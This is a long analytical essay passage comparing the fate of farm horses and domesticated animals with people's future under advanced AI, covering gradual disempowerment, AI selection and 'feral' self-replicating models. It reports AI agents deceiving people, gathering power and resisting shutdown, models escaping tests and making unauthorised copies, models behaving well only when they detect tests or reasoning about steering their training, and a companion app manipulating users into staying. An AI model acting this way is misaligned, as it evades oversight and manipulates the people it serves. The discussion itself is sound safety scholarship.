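Tractors did the work faster and for less money. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in the American South which found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost per acre of some jobs by up to half. Horses also need feed on days when they don't work, while an idle tractor uses no fuel. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year.

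Individual farms switched from horses and mules to tractors gradually. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes a long stage in which farmers kept both, largely because early tractors could not do every job. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time tractors outnumbered horses and mules. The last working animals did light jobs such as planting and weeding, many of them on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, whose owners could not afford a tractor.

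For the first twenty years, farmers could have produced the whole decline in horse numbers by breeding fewer foals, without killing any healthy animals. If a farm horse lives for about 20 years, about 5% of the horses in a herd of steady size die each year and foals replace them. In the 1920s and 1930s, numbers fell by about 3% a year. Breeding two foals for every five horses that died would produce that decline. In the 1920s, Time reported that the Department of Agriculture was urging farmers to breed more mares, but the numbers kept falling.

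The herd shrank by about 6% a year in the 1940s and more than 9% a year in the 1950s. An ageing herd dies off faster than a young one, but probably not that fast, so by then farmers must have been getting rid of animals that could have lived longer. Csorba's figures support this. Federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food in 1940 and 357,000 in 1952, with a total of about 3.4 million from 1940 to 1958.

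Csorba adds that about 49% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1956 became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. The true share was probably lower, because Csorba measured disappearances by the year-to-year drop in the total, which leaves out every dead horse that a foal replaced. Still, many American farm horses became pet food.

None of this required anyone to dislike horses. A farmer only had to decide not to breed a mare one spring, or to sell a dealer an old gelding that had worked six days all year. Some farmers must have kept horses out of affection, but they had to pay for feed while competing with neighbours who didn't.

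Unlike silkworms, horses can survive without people, and some herds do. But there was no room for 25 million of them to live that way. Farmers owned the grassland as well as the horses, and by 1915 feeding working animals took roughly a quarter of the country's cropland.

Horse numbers later recovered somewhat. According to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, the 2002 farm census counted 3.7 million horses and their relatives, 19.3% more than in 1997 and about a quarter more than in 1959. The American Horse Council Foundation, an industry body, estimated that there were 9.2 million horses in 2003, including the many kept in places too small to count as farms. By its estimates, recreation was the most common use, followed by showing. People still liked horses after they no longer needed them, and more people could afford one as incomes rose.

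### Are workers like horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief wrote in 1983 that people's role as the most important factor of production would shrink as the horse's had, when tractors first reduced it and then ended it. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Gregory Clark wrote that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. He argued that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

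Clark's remark bears on a common reassurance from economists, that even if machines are better at everything, people will still have a comparative advantage in some work because machines are more useful elsewhere. That is correct, and it was correct for horses too, but it doesn't guarantee that the work left to them will pay enough to live on.

So far, people have fared differently from horses. The number of people working on American farms fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, according to the economists Steckel and White, while the country's population more than tripled. Farm workers and their children found jobs in factories and offices. Horses were valued as workers for their strength and speed, and once engines supplied both more cheaply, they had no other work to move into.

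Whether the comparison holds for AI therefore depends on whether people will have other work to move into. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may differ from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, because it could compete with people at nearly all mental work. In the paper's simple model, AI takes over every task by a fixed date. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, but collapse before AI takes over the last one. The history of the horse followed the same pattern, so high wages during the early years of automation would be poor evidence that wages will stay high.

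The usual replies concern things that people have and horses never did. People are customers, they own property and they vote.

Unlike horses, people are also customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. But being customers protects people only if they have an income from somewhere other than work. Most customers get their money from work, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A business that replaced all its workers would still need somebody to sell to, but if wages disappeared, businesses could still sell to each other, to governments and to whoever owned the machines.

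Owning property could protect people from the effects of automation, as long as the law enforces their ownership. Someone who owns shares in AI companies gains when those companies replace workers, whereas horses owned no part of the companies that made tractors. But few people own enough to be protected this way. The poorer half of American households hold about 2.5% of the country's household wealth.

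The remaining reply is that people can vote. In "Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee stressed that people, unlike horses, can choose to prevent their own economic irrelevance. They can vote to tax the profits from machines and share out the money. This is the best of the three replies, because voters could also use their votes to fix what is wrong with the other two. But it assumes that governments will still do what voters want when they no longer need those voters for anything else.

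### When a state stops needing its people

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that assumption. They use "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in each. This can happen without any AI seizing power or disobeying anyone. They argue that these systems have served people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and pass on ideas. They think this dependence may matter more than the steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

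Samuel Butler argued that machines would be kind to us because they needed us. The argument here is similar, except that the state needs people. The state is also the clearest case to follow step by step.

Imagine a government that raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from ordinary people's wages and spending. If a quarter of the population strikes or refuses to pay, the government loses 20 units, a fifth of its income. It has good reason to avoid that. It also has good reason to pay for schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Then AI takes over most work, and the government raises 200 units, 180 from AI companies' profits and 20 from everyone else. The same protest now costs it 5 units, or 2.5% of its income. The government is twice as rich and could easily be more generous, but its people have lost most of their leverage over it.

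**Force.** A government needs soldiers and police, and they can refuse orders, so it can't treat the families they come from too badly. If machines do most of the watching and fighting, far fewer people can refuse. Better surveillance could also let the government stop protests before they start, which would remove the threat of revolt that has restrained even dictators.

Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply rules, and people can question them. If AI drafts and interprets the laws and runs government offices, citizens may need another AI to understand the rules. Politicians may still make the decisions in name, while relying on AI for advice about which laws to pass and what existing law requires.

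Elections can continue throughout. But by this stage, a government that ignores the result or narrows what voters can decide faces much less risk of strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny than it once would have.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to take these steps. AI officials would be cheaper and quicker, and would not take bribes or build followings. A country that kept human soldiers while its rivals automated might lose a war. Life could also improve for a long time, with less crime and better services. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome relative disempowerment if people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, much as land that had fed horses went to other uses once tractors replaced them. The paper compares people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial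 farm, housed and fed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

Even the comfortable version is domination in Philip Pettit's sense, however well the government treats people.

The best real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that became more independent of their people, but studies of oil's effect on democracy disagree. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one.

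Norway gives some hope that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. But it is only a partial test, because every oil state so far has needed at least some of its people. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and relies on them to run its hospitals, army and oil platforms.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

One objection is that a society has several centres of power, which can correct each other. If companies stop serving people, the state can regulate them, and if the state does, the public can turn against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can influence each other just as effectively for harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway governments and public attitudes. An AI industry that earned most of a country's income would have far more money to spend, and a government that depended on it for revenue would be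 reluctant to resist.

The paper argues that sharing out the profits, the remedy most people think of first, moves the problem without removing it. If people live on government payments, the government gains leverage over them just as they lose theirs over it. This seems right, but the effect depends on how the profits are shared. Shares in AI companies that people own outright would give a minister less power than a monthly payment the minister can stop, though people would still rely on courts to protect their shares. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in their 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse", and accordingly put much of their hope in spreading control of AI widely.

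Others find it hard to believe that people would let this happen. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each step would be attractive to whoever took it, and that competitors would displace anyone who held back. A farmer in 1935 who foresaw that tractors would replace horses still had to sell corn at the same price as the neighbours. But unlike farmers, who had no reason to band together to save the horse, people have a very strong reason to do so to save themselves. Competition makes cooperation difficult, but countries have sometimes managed it, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

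Another objection is that people would stay in charge if AI systems faithfully did what they wanted. The paper argues that this isn't enough, because every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted out of their control. For example, an obedient AI working for a company would help it lobby against a tax. But the paper may underrate how much good advisers could help. Someone with an honest and very capable AI could ask it where society was heading and what to demand now. That would work only if ordinary people had such advisers too, and acted on the advice while they still had bargaining power.

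The argument also depends on AI becoming cheaper than people at nearly everything that matters, including police work and soldiering. A few remaining jobs would not preserve people's influence, just as the last cotton farms that still used horses did little for horses as a whole, but a few indispensable jobs might. If only fifty engineers could keep the power stations running, they would have great influence, though it is less clear that they would use it to help anyone else.

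Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing this outcome. They suggest measuring it first, for instance by tracking how much economic output comes from AI and how many major company decisions AI systems make. They also propose limiting how much influence AI can accumulate and strengthening people's control over institutions.

### Would machines keep people as pets?

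If people lose their usefulness and their influence, they might still get by if they are liked. The idea is old. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, remarked that people will one day be to robots what dogs are to humans. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* (August 2026) treats the remark as a warning, but Shannon is usually quoted as adding that he was rooting for the machines.

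A widely shared post in 2026 presented the idea cheerfully. Huxiu's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title means "Is AI domesticating people the next episode of people domesticating dogs?", quotes it in translation. According to the post, dogs stumbled on their own equivalent of superintelligence about 20,000 years ago. They live among wonders they cannot understand, and beings whose thoughts they cannot follow meet their every need. This has worked out well for dogs, in the post's account, because there are now about a billion of them, most are fairly happy, and hardly any have a job.

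The post describes a pet in a prosperous home, but most dogs are free-living. Even pets are worse off in one way that the post omits, since people decide whether they breed. A count of a billion dogs also has the same weakness as Stephen Budiansky's count of sheep and cattle.

Still, the post is partly right. A well-kept pet dog probably has a better life than most wolves, and it has that life without being much use to anyone. Most people would rather live like that than be turned out to starve, though they would give up any say in how they lived.

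That loss troubled Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, in a speech to business people on 2 December 2026. Borrowing a phrase from Elon Musk, he said Kazakhs would not let their descendants live as "domestic labradors" in a world ruled by AI. APN's *Президент Казахстана высказался о будущем человечества в качестве домашних животных* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Tokayev describes people living together in a single "matrix" run by a superintelligence and says some experts already call its dictatorship inevitable.

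Tokayev's remedy was a building programme. Life.ru's *Токаев предупредил об угрозе превращения людей в домашних питомцев ИИ* (2026) lists hospitals, schools, theatres, power stations and railways, with AI helping to build them. Tokayev said that nobody could take away what Kazakhstan built for its people. These things are worth building, but they address a different worry. Good veterinary care improves a dog's life without giving it control over its owner, and hospitals and theatres likewise improve people's lives without giving them any more control over whoever runs the power stations.

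Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, prefers a different comparison. As APN notes, he has often said that humanity's best chance is to be like a child with a motherly AI. A baby does no useful work and costs a lot to raise, but its mother looks after it because evolution gave her strong instincts to do so. Nobody yet knows how to give a machine such instincts reliably. Hinton's comparison also leaves people permanently dependent, whereas children grow up.

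Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks even the pet's life is too much to hope for. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would have strange goals that nobody chose, and that keeping people happy and free is almost never the best way to achieve such goals. The AI would soon stop needing human workers and would gain little from trading with people. If it wanted something like pets, it could make ones that suited it better than humans. People would die because it had other plans for the planet, not because it hated them.

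People who wanted animal companions bred wolves, over many generations, into dogs such as pugs. A machine that enjoyed human company might likewise keep something descended from humans that people today would be sorry to see.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has disputed the rest of the argument in an exchange with Soares. He argues that a superintelligence would need very few resources to keep people alive, so it would have to care about them only slightly. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and a civilization that could use all the rest would hardly miss it. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a billionaire would hardly miss 77 dollars either, yet won't give them to a stranger who asks. A little goodwill may be enough when helping takes so little, but an AI would still need to have some, and the underlying disagreement is about whether it would.

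### Why the dog did better than the horse

In 1952, American plants were turning hundreds of thousands of horses into food for dogs and cats. The horses had done far more for the economy than the dogs had. How the animals fared depended on how useful they were, how much people liked them and what they cost to keep.

| Animal | Usefulness | Liking | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horse after the tractor | Mostly gone | Varied by owner | High, all year round | Numbers fell by 88% |
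| Riding horse | Sport and pleasure | High | High, but owners pay gladly | Partial recovery |
| Pet dog | Mainly company | High | Moderate | Large, well-fed population |
| Street dog | Little | Mixed | Almost nothing | Large population, despite culls |

Usefulness protected horses very well until something cheaper could do their work, and then it stopped protecting them at all. Street dogs show that a population can survive without being useful or much loved if it lives on what people throw away, but only while nobody has another use for the rubbish or the street. The Huxiu essay makes a similar point about ants, which people kill by the million, without ill will, when they build a road.

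Of the reasons people keep animals, affection has lasted longest. Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) observes that dogs evolved alongside people and made people fond of them, and that people now buy them clothes, toys and advanced surgery. Owners keep spending when the dog is too old to fetch a stick. An animal kept out of affection no longer has to be useful, so a cheaper substitute is less of a threat to it.

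But people's liking for animals also gives way to convenience. The Huxiu essay describes experiments by the psychologists Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian in which people rated the mind of an animal in a photograph. Those who learned that it was about to be slaughtered rated its intelligence and capacity to feel pain lower than those who thought it would stay in its field. People seem to adjust their opinion of an animal to suit their plans for it. A machine might feel no guilt and so have no need to do this, but the experiments are a warning against relying on sympathy when it conflicts with a strong interest.

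People also favoured light, quick horses for riding. Most heavy plough horses are not pleasant to ride, and the Suffolk Punch, which had worked the fields of eastern England for centuries, nearly died out.

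## People breeding AI models: which side is domesticated

After tractors replaced horses on farms, breeders decided which kinds of horse would survive. AI developers now decide which models survive, and no AI decides which people have children. On that view, AI is the domesticated party, and Samuel Butler was wrong to give that role to people.

### How one model leads to the next

A developer first trains a large network to predict text, which teaches it a great deal but does not yet make it much use as an assistant. The developer then gives it tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this stage for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which practised in many varied simulated workspaces. Further training rewards helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. Throughout,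 the developer tries different data and settings, tests the resulting versions, discards most of them and releases the best.

Developing AI models resembles breeding in that versions differ, some do better than others, and later ones inherit from earlier ones. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on an earlier model in the same series, mentions self-distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a previous version of itself. Users' approval also influences which traits last.

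But training only partly resembles breeding. Lyudmila Trut used her tests to choose which foxes would have pups, and the tests left the foxes themselves much as they were. Developers use a model's scores in training to change the model itself, which is more like taming. Unlike a hand-raised cheetah's cubs, which start out wild, a copy of a trained model has everything the original learned. Developers also make changes on purpose, with some idea of what will happen, and they can borrow directly from competitors, while a farmer who wants the fleece of a neighbour's sheep has to breed for it.

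### Does competition favour selfish AI?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that people will lose control of this process. Companies and armies will adopt whichever AI agents work best, copy them and abandon the others. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to win. Over many rounds, the surviving agents will be those that deceive people, gather power and make themselves hard to switch off, for instance by becoming essential to a power grid. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. This could happen without anyone wanting it, and a few careful developers could not prevent it, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

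How fast cheating spreads depends on how quickly agents multiply and how often people catch the cheats. Suppose 1% of agents cheat, and they make 2% more copies of themselves per round than honest agents do. The ratio of cheats to honest agents then grows by a factor of 1.02 each round, so cheats make up half the population after about 232 rounds. That takes more than two centuries if each round is a yearly product release, but only about ten days if agents copy themselves every hour.

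If people find and delete 5% of the cheats in each round, the factor becomes 1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969, and the cheats slowly disappear. They would still take over if people caught less than about 2% of them per round.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich think people can keep catching AI models that cheat. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind. People have usually killed dogs that attacked them, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated in the same way, because people decide which models to develop and release.

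They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe". An army could breed AI to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight. They use "going feral" to describe AI systems copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power, and they agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is control of reproduction, which Lord and colleagues reject because most dogs would fail it. An AI that escaped and copied itself onto other people's servers would be feral by this test, but it would still depend on people for electricity and machines, much as a street dog depends on their rubbish.

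Boudry and Friederich's best evidence that competition need not reward recklessness comes from aviation. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI agent that breaks the law for its owner without being noticed harms somebody else, and the owner may be happy with the result. Boudry and Friederich also concede that nuclear and aviation engineers know fairly well what can go wrong, while a general-purpose AI could fail in many more ways.

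Breeding for docility has limits in animals, too. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry notes that after thousands of years of domestication, cattle still fight for their lives at slaughter. He wants developers to go further than cattle breeders did and make AI without any instinct for self-preservation.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote in *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the tests and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems spread in the open and those that copy themselves best become common.

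Their main warning is about ecosystems. In Tierra, an early artificial life experiment, small programs copied themselves inside a sealed computer environment and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then parasites of those parasites, though nobody had programmed this behavior. Trying to eradicate such replicators could make things worse, because the survivors would be those best at evading it, as with bacteria and antibiotics.

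The comparison with animal breeding may make AI developers seem safer than they are. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers selected for traits that left their control intact, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which may erode control. The NESS (2026) adds that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. The fox experiment doesn't address this problem, because Trut selected for tameness alone. AI developers want both tameness and intelligence, and they have no precedent for what happens when intelligence grows faster than tameness.

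Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess computers have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. This is weak evidence about general models because, as Boudry and Friederich write in their own paper, a chess program has no knowledge of what it is or how it was trained.

Another dispute concerns who does the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify models whose internal numbers are public, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of people with different wishes are still breeders, and that medieval farmers produced dogs and crops this way. He is right that selection by many breeders is not blind. But the more breeders there are, the more likely it is that one wants something harmful, and then no single policy can keep every model docile.

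The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that improves AI coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Good versions become parents themselves. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding, though unusually automated, because people chose the programming tests and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

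Boudry condensed his case into a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", which *PNAS* published in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They wrote that this made an ecosystem possible, though it was not yet evolution. They wanted regulation before the danger became obvious, because the possible outcomes included the collapse of society.

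Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. Testers who run 10,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure. If a million people then each give the model ten tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes. That is true, but a dog with a hidden flaw bites the people near it, while a flawed model can run in millions of places at once. Boudry also objects to the appeal to precaution because refusing a technology also causes harm, and cites deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power.

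One reader of that essay brought up an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape is a serious failure of control, but it doesn't by itself establish a feral population. Several of Trut's tame foxes also escaped, and they came back. For a population to evolve, escaped copies must make further copies, with inherited differences that affect which ones spread.

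Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose measuring how close a system is to this point. Inspectors would check whether it can start new copies of itself or reach outside resources such as rented computers, whether changes to its instructions, memory or code persist, and what produces new variants and favours some over others. Developers would have to record each agent's ancestry, as in a stud book. This seems more useful than arguing over whether AI in general is domestic or feral, because a chatbot may pass checks that a self-modifying agent fails.

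The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks some will eventually get loose through accident or malice. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI hunting down feral AI. A feral AI would at least start with the habits its developers had trained into it, as a feral dog starts with a domestic dog's habits. But dingoes have become more wolf-like over thousands of years, and software that copied itself hourly could go through as many generations in months.

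Müller and colleagues also think evolvable AI could become a major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) calls this claim premature because the growing complexity they cite also occurs in ordinary evolution.

### A fox could not work out what the breeder wanted

When Trut put a stick into a cage, the fox did not know that its reaction would determine whether it had pups. It might learn that calm behaviour brought food, but it could not fake tameness for the sake of its descendants. Trut could therefore largely trust that a calm fox was tame.

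Developers cannot count on this. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. If cheats in the earlier example recognised most tests and behaved well in them, the catch rate might fall from 5% to 1%. The factor would then be 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, and the cheats would spread again even with testing in every round.

Boudry and Friederich find this possibility close to circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it must already be selfish. They add that natural selection would explain the selfishness only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

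A finding from October 2026 weakens the charge of circularity. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its conduct in training will shape later models. In the paper's examples, the model appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

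This shows that a model can take its own "breeding" into account without anyone suggesting it, which no fox could do. It also suggests that a model need not be selfish to try to steer its training, since it may do so to preserve some goal, good or bad. It does not show that GLM-5.3 was hiding bad goals, or that its reasoning changed later models.

Developers have one advantage over Trut, who could not test a fox twice without the fox remembering the first test. A developer can run identical copies of a model through thousands of slightly different situations, with no copy remembering another's test, and check whether the model behaves well only when something hints at a test. A model that reliably spots the hints would still pass.

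### Did wheat domesticate people?

AI could reshape people's lives even if people are the ones breeding it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known claim of this kind about a crop when he wrote in *Sapiens* (2014) that wheat domesticated people rather than the other way round. This wild grass from the Middle East came to cover an area roughly ten times the size of Britain because people cleared stones, carried water and pulled weeds for it. Michael Pollan had already told the history of apples, tulips, cannabis and potatoes from the plants' side in *The Botany of Desire* (2001).

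Early farmers' skeletons give the claim some support. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, Theya Molleson found damaged toes, knees and lower backs, mainly in women, and attributed the damage to long hours kneeling to grind grain. Alison Macintosh and colleagues reported in 2017 that women among Central Europe's first farmers had arm bones 11 to 16% stronger for their size than those of modern rowers. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, which suggests poorer food or more illness in childhood.

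Farming may also have taken up more time. Mark Dyble and colleagues found in 2019 that Agta people in the Philippines who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, compared with 20 for those who mainly foraged. The Agta are a modern people with modern neighbours, so their hours are only a rough guide to the Stone Age.

Skeletons can also mislead. Many diseases mark the bones only of people who survive them for some time, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone tougher than a neighbour who died quickly. Farming also fed more people, who had children closer together. Once a village had grown on grain, the surrounding land could not have supported everyone by hunting and gathering, so its people could not all go back to foraging, though nobody had planned this. Domestic wheat had come to depend on people too, because it holds on to its seeds until somebody threshes them.

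The farmers therefore depended on wheat, but this does not mean that wheat controlled them. A plant has no aims, and it cannot notice that farmers are about to leave and act to keep them. Boudry and Friederich argue similarly that breeders' liking for floppy ears is enough to explain why cocker spaniels have them, without supposing that the dogs' genes manipulate the breeders.

Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry answers that any purposes in these cases belong to people. His argument is more convincing about the word "control", but the examples still matter because a plant can greatly affect the people who breed it, including by causing addiction, without wanting anything.

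Rulers also used farmers' dependence on wheat for their own ends. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that early states favoured cereals because the grain ripens above ground at about the same time, which makes it easy to see, measure and tax. Growing wheat already tied farmers to one place, and some of those states also used force to keep them from leaving.

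Unlike wheat, an AI model can respond to the person using it. A companion app, for example, can answer a user's goodbye with a message that delays their leaving. This is much closer to control than anything a plant does, whether or not the model has aims. A developer can therefore control a model through selection while the model influences its users, who had little say in that selection.

Media scholars use "domestication" to mean the way users fit a new technology into their daily lives. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, argue that language models change too often for users to finish this process. They interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used such models, and describe students who distrust the tool but keep using it and checking its work, because giving it up would mean falling behind. The pressure came from colleagues who used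 AI and from departments that had come to expect it, rather than from anything a chatbot did.

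## Which mechanisms carry over to AI and which do not

Several mechanisms kept domestic animals under human control, and each can work without the others. The table compares them with what happens between people and AI. The last column rates only the evidence about AI.

| Mechanism | What it needed in animals | Between people and AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to easy provision | Food or shelter that took less effort than the wild kind | Present: quick answers, finished work, company | Strong that people come, weaker on the effects |
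| Inherited selection for tameness | Calmer animals leaving more young for many generations | Could act on people only over centuries | Speculation |
| Control of breeding | People choosing the parents or killing the rest | Developers do this to models, but no AI does it to people | Strong |
| Learned dependence | An animal losing an ability, or never gaining it, within its lifetime | Present for some tasks, mostly among learners | Moderate, mainly from short experiments |
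| Closed exit | Lost abilities, nowhere to go, or a better-adapted competitor | Partial: hard for some users and firms | Weak |
| Care that lasts while the keeper has a reason | Work, meat, wool or affection | Present in companies that need customers, a forecast for states and for AI itself | Mostly argument from horses and oil states |

Attraction and learned dependence carry over to AI best because neither requires genetic change. An acacia ant can lose the use of its sucrose-digesting enzyme within one lifetime, just as a student can fail to learn algebra.

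Giving up AI is hard for a different reason than returning to the wild is. A domestic silkworm can't feed itself in a mulberry tree because of the genes it inherited. Someone who gives up AI can usually relearn the skills they have lost, but may fall behind colleagues who still use it. Giving it up is therefore much harder for one person than for a whole profession acting together. The dingo's ancestors needed many generations to manage without people, whereas a profession might need only a few years to manage without AI.

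People control the breeding of models, rather than models controlling the breeding of people. The remaining mechanism is inherited tameness, which produced the friendly foxes and which talk of AI "domesticating" people often seems to imply.

### Ten generations of foxes and ten of people

Ten human generations take 250 to 300 years, compared with about ten years for the foxes. A change that began with the first popular chatbots would therefore reach its tenth human generation around 2300.

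Selection on people would probably also be much weaker. Suppose the half of the population that defers more readily to machines has 10% more children than the other half, and that this trait is as heritable as tameness was in farm foxes. On the scale used for the foxes, where the starting average was 50, the human average would rise by about 1.3 points in ten generations. Choosing fox parents as strictly as Lyudmila Trut did should add about 6 points in the first year, which is more than a thousand times as fast per year. The 10% is invented, and the real difference could even favour people who defer less.

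In a 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, considered how AI might alter human evolution. He summarises the paper in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. He uses dogs as a model because AI might change people as unintentionally as people changed wolves. If machines do more of the remembering, human brains may evolve to be smaller. That would make births safer, and people could still do remarkable things as long as they had access to the AI. But their children would inherit the need for help, as silkworms do, whereas a shop assistant's reliance on a calculator is not inherited.

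Brooks also thinks a helpful partner can turn into a parasite. His example is social media, which began as a way to keep in touch and now takes time from sleep and friends. If this affected who had children, people who could ignore posts designed to enrage them might become more common. AI friends and lovers might make people warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or more content to be alone. He admits he may very well be wrong.

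The example of the enraging posts is more interesting than that of the shrinking brain, because in it selection makes people harder to influence. In the scavenging account, wolves that tolerated people raised more pups. By contrast, if people who like AI companions have fewer children than others, and that preference is partly inherited, later generations will like AI companions less. Companions could also lower everyone's birth rate equally, which would shrink the population without changing its temperament.

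Mitelut and colleagues, whose warning about domestication concerns people's goals, partly agree that AI is unlikely to change human biological needs.

### Did people domesticate themselves?

People may have evolved to be more docile long before AI existed. Biologists call this human self-domestication, although it is not domestication in the usual sense because it involves no second species. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, name Brian Hare and Richard Wrangham as two of the idea's leading proponents. Hare argues that selection for friendliness within groups dominated late human evolution.

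*Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) gives killing the main role in human self-domestication. Wrangham defines self-domestication as a reduced tendency towards reactive aggression, meaning hot-tempered responses to provocation. He builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea that bullied men banded together to kill violent leaders. In his account, once people could talk well enough to plot, they could kill a bully at little risk to themselves. A group able to do that could kill anyone, so selfish and troublesome people also had good reason to conform. Wrangham compares this conformity to a self-imposed tax that keeps people safe from the group. He thinks the process began about 300,000 years, or at least 12,000 generations, ago.

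On this account, humans became docile less because of anything like scraps at a camp than because of something like the Cretan owner's slaughter of the sheep that kept escaping. The process also took a very long time. If each generation killed the most aggressive 2% of its men before they had children, the average score on the fox scale would shift by less than one point in ten generations. Such small shifts can add up over thousands of generations, but they would hardly matter over the few centuries in which AI might do the selecting.

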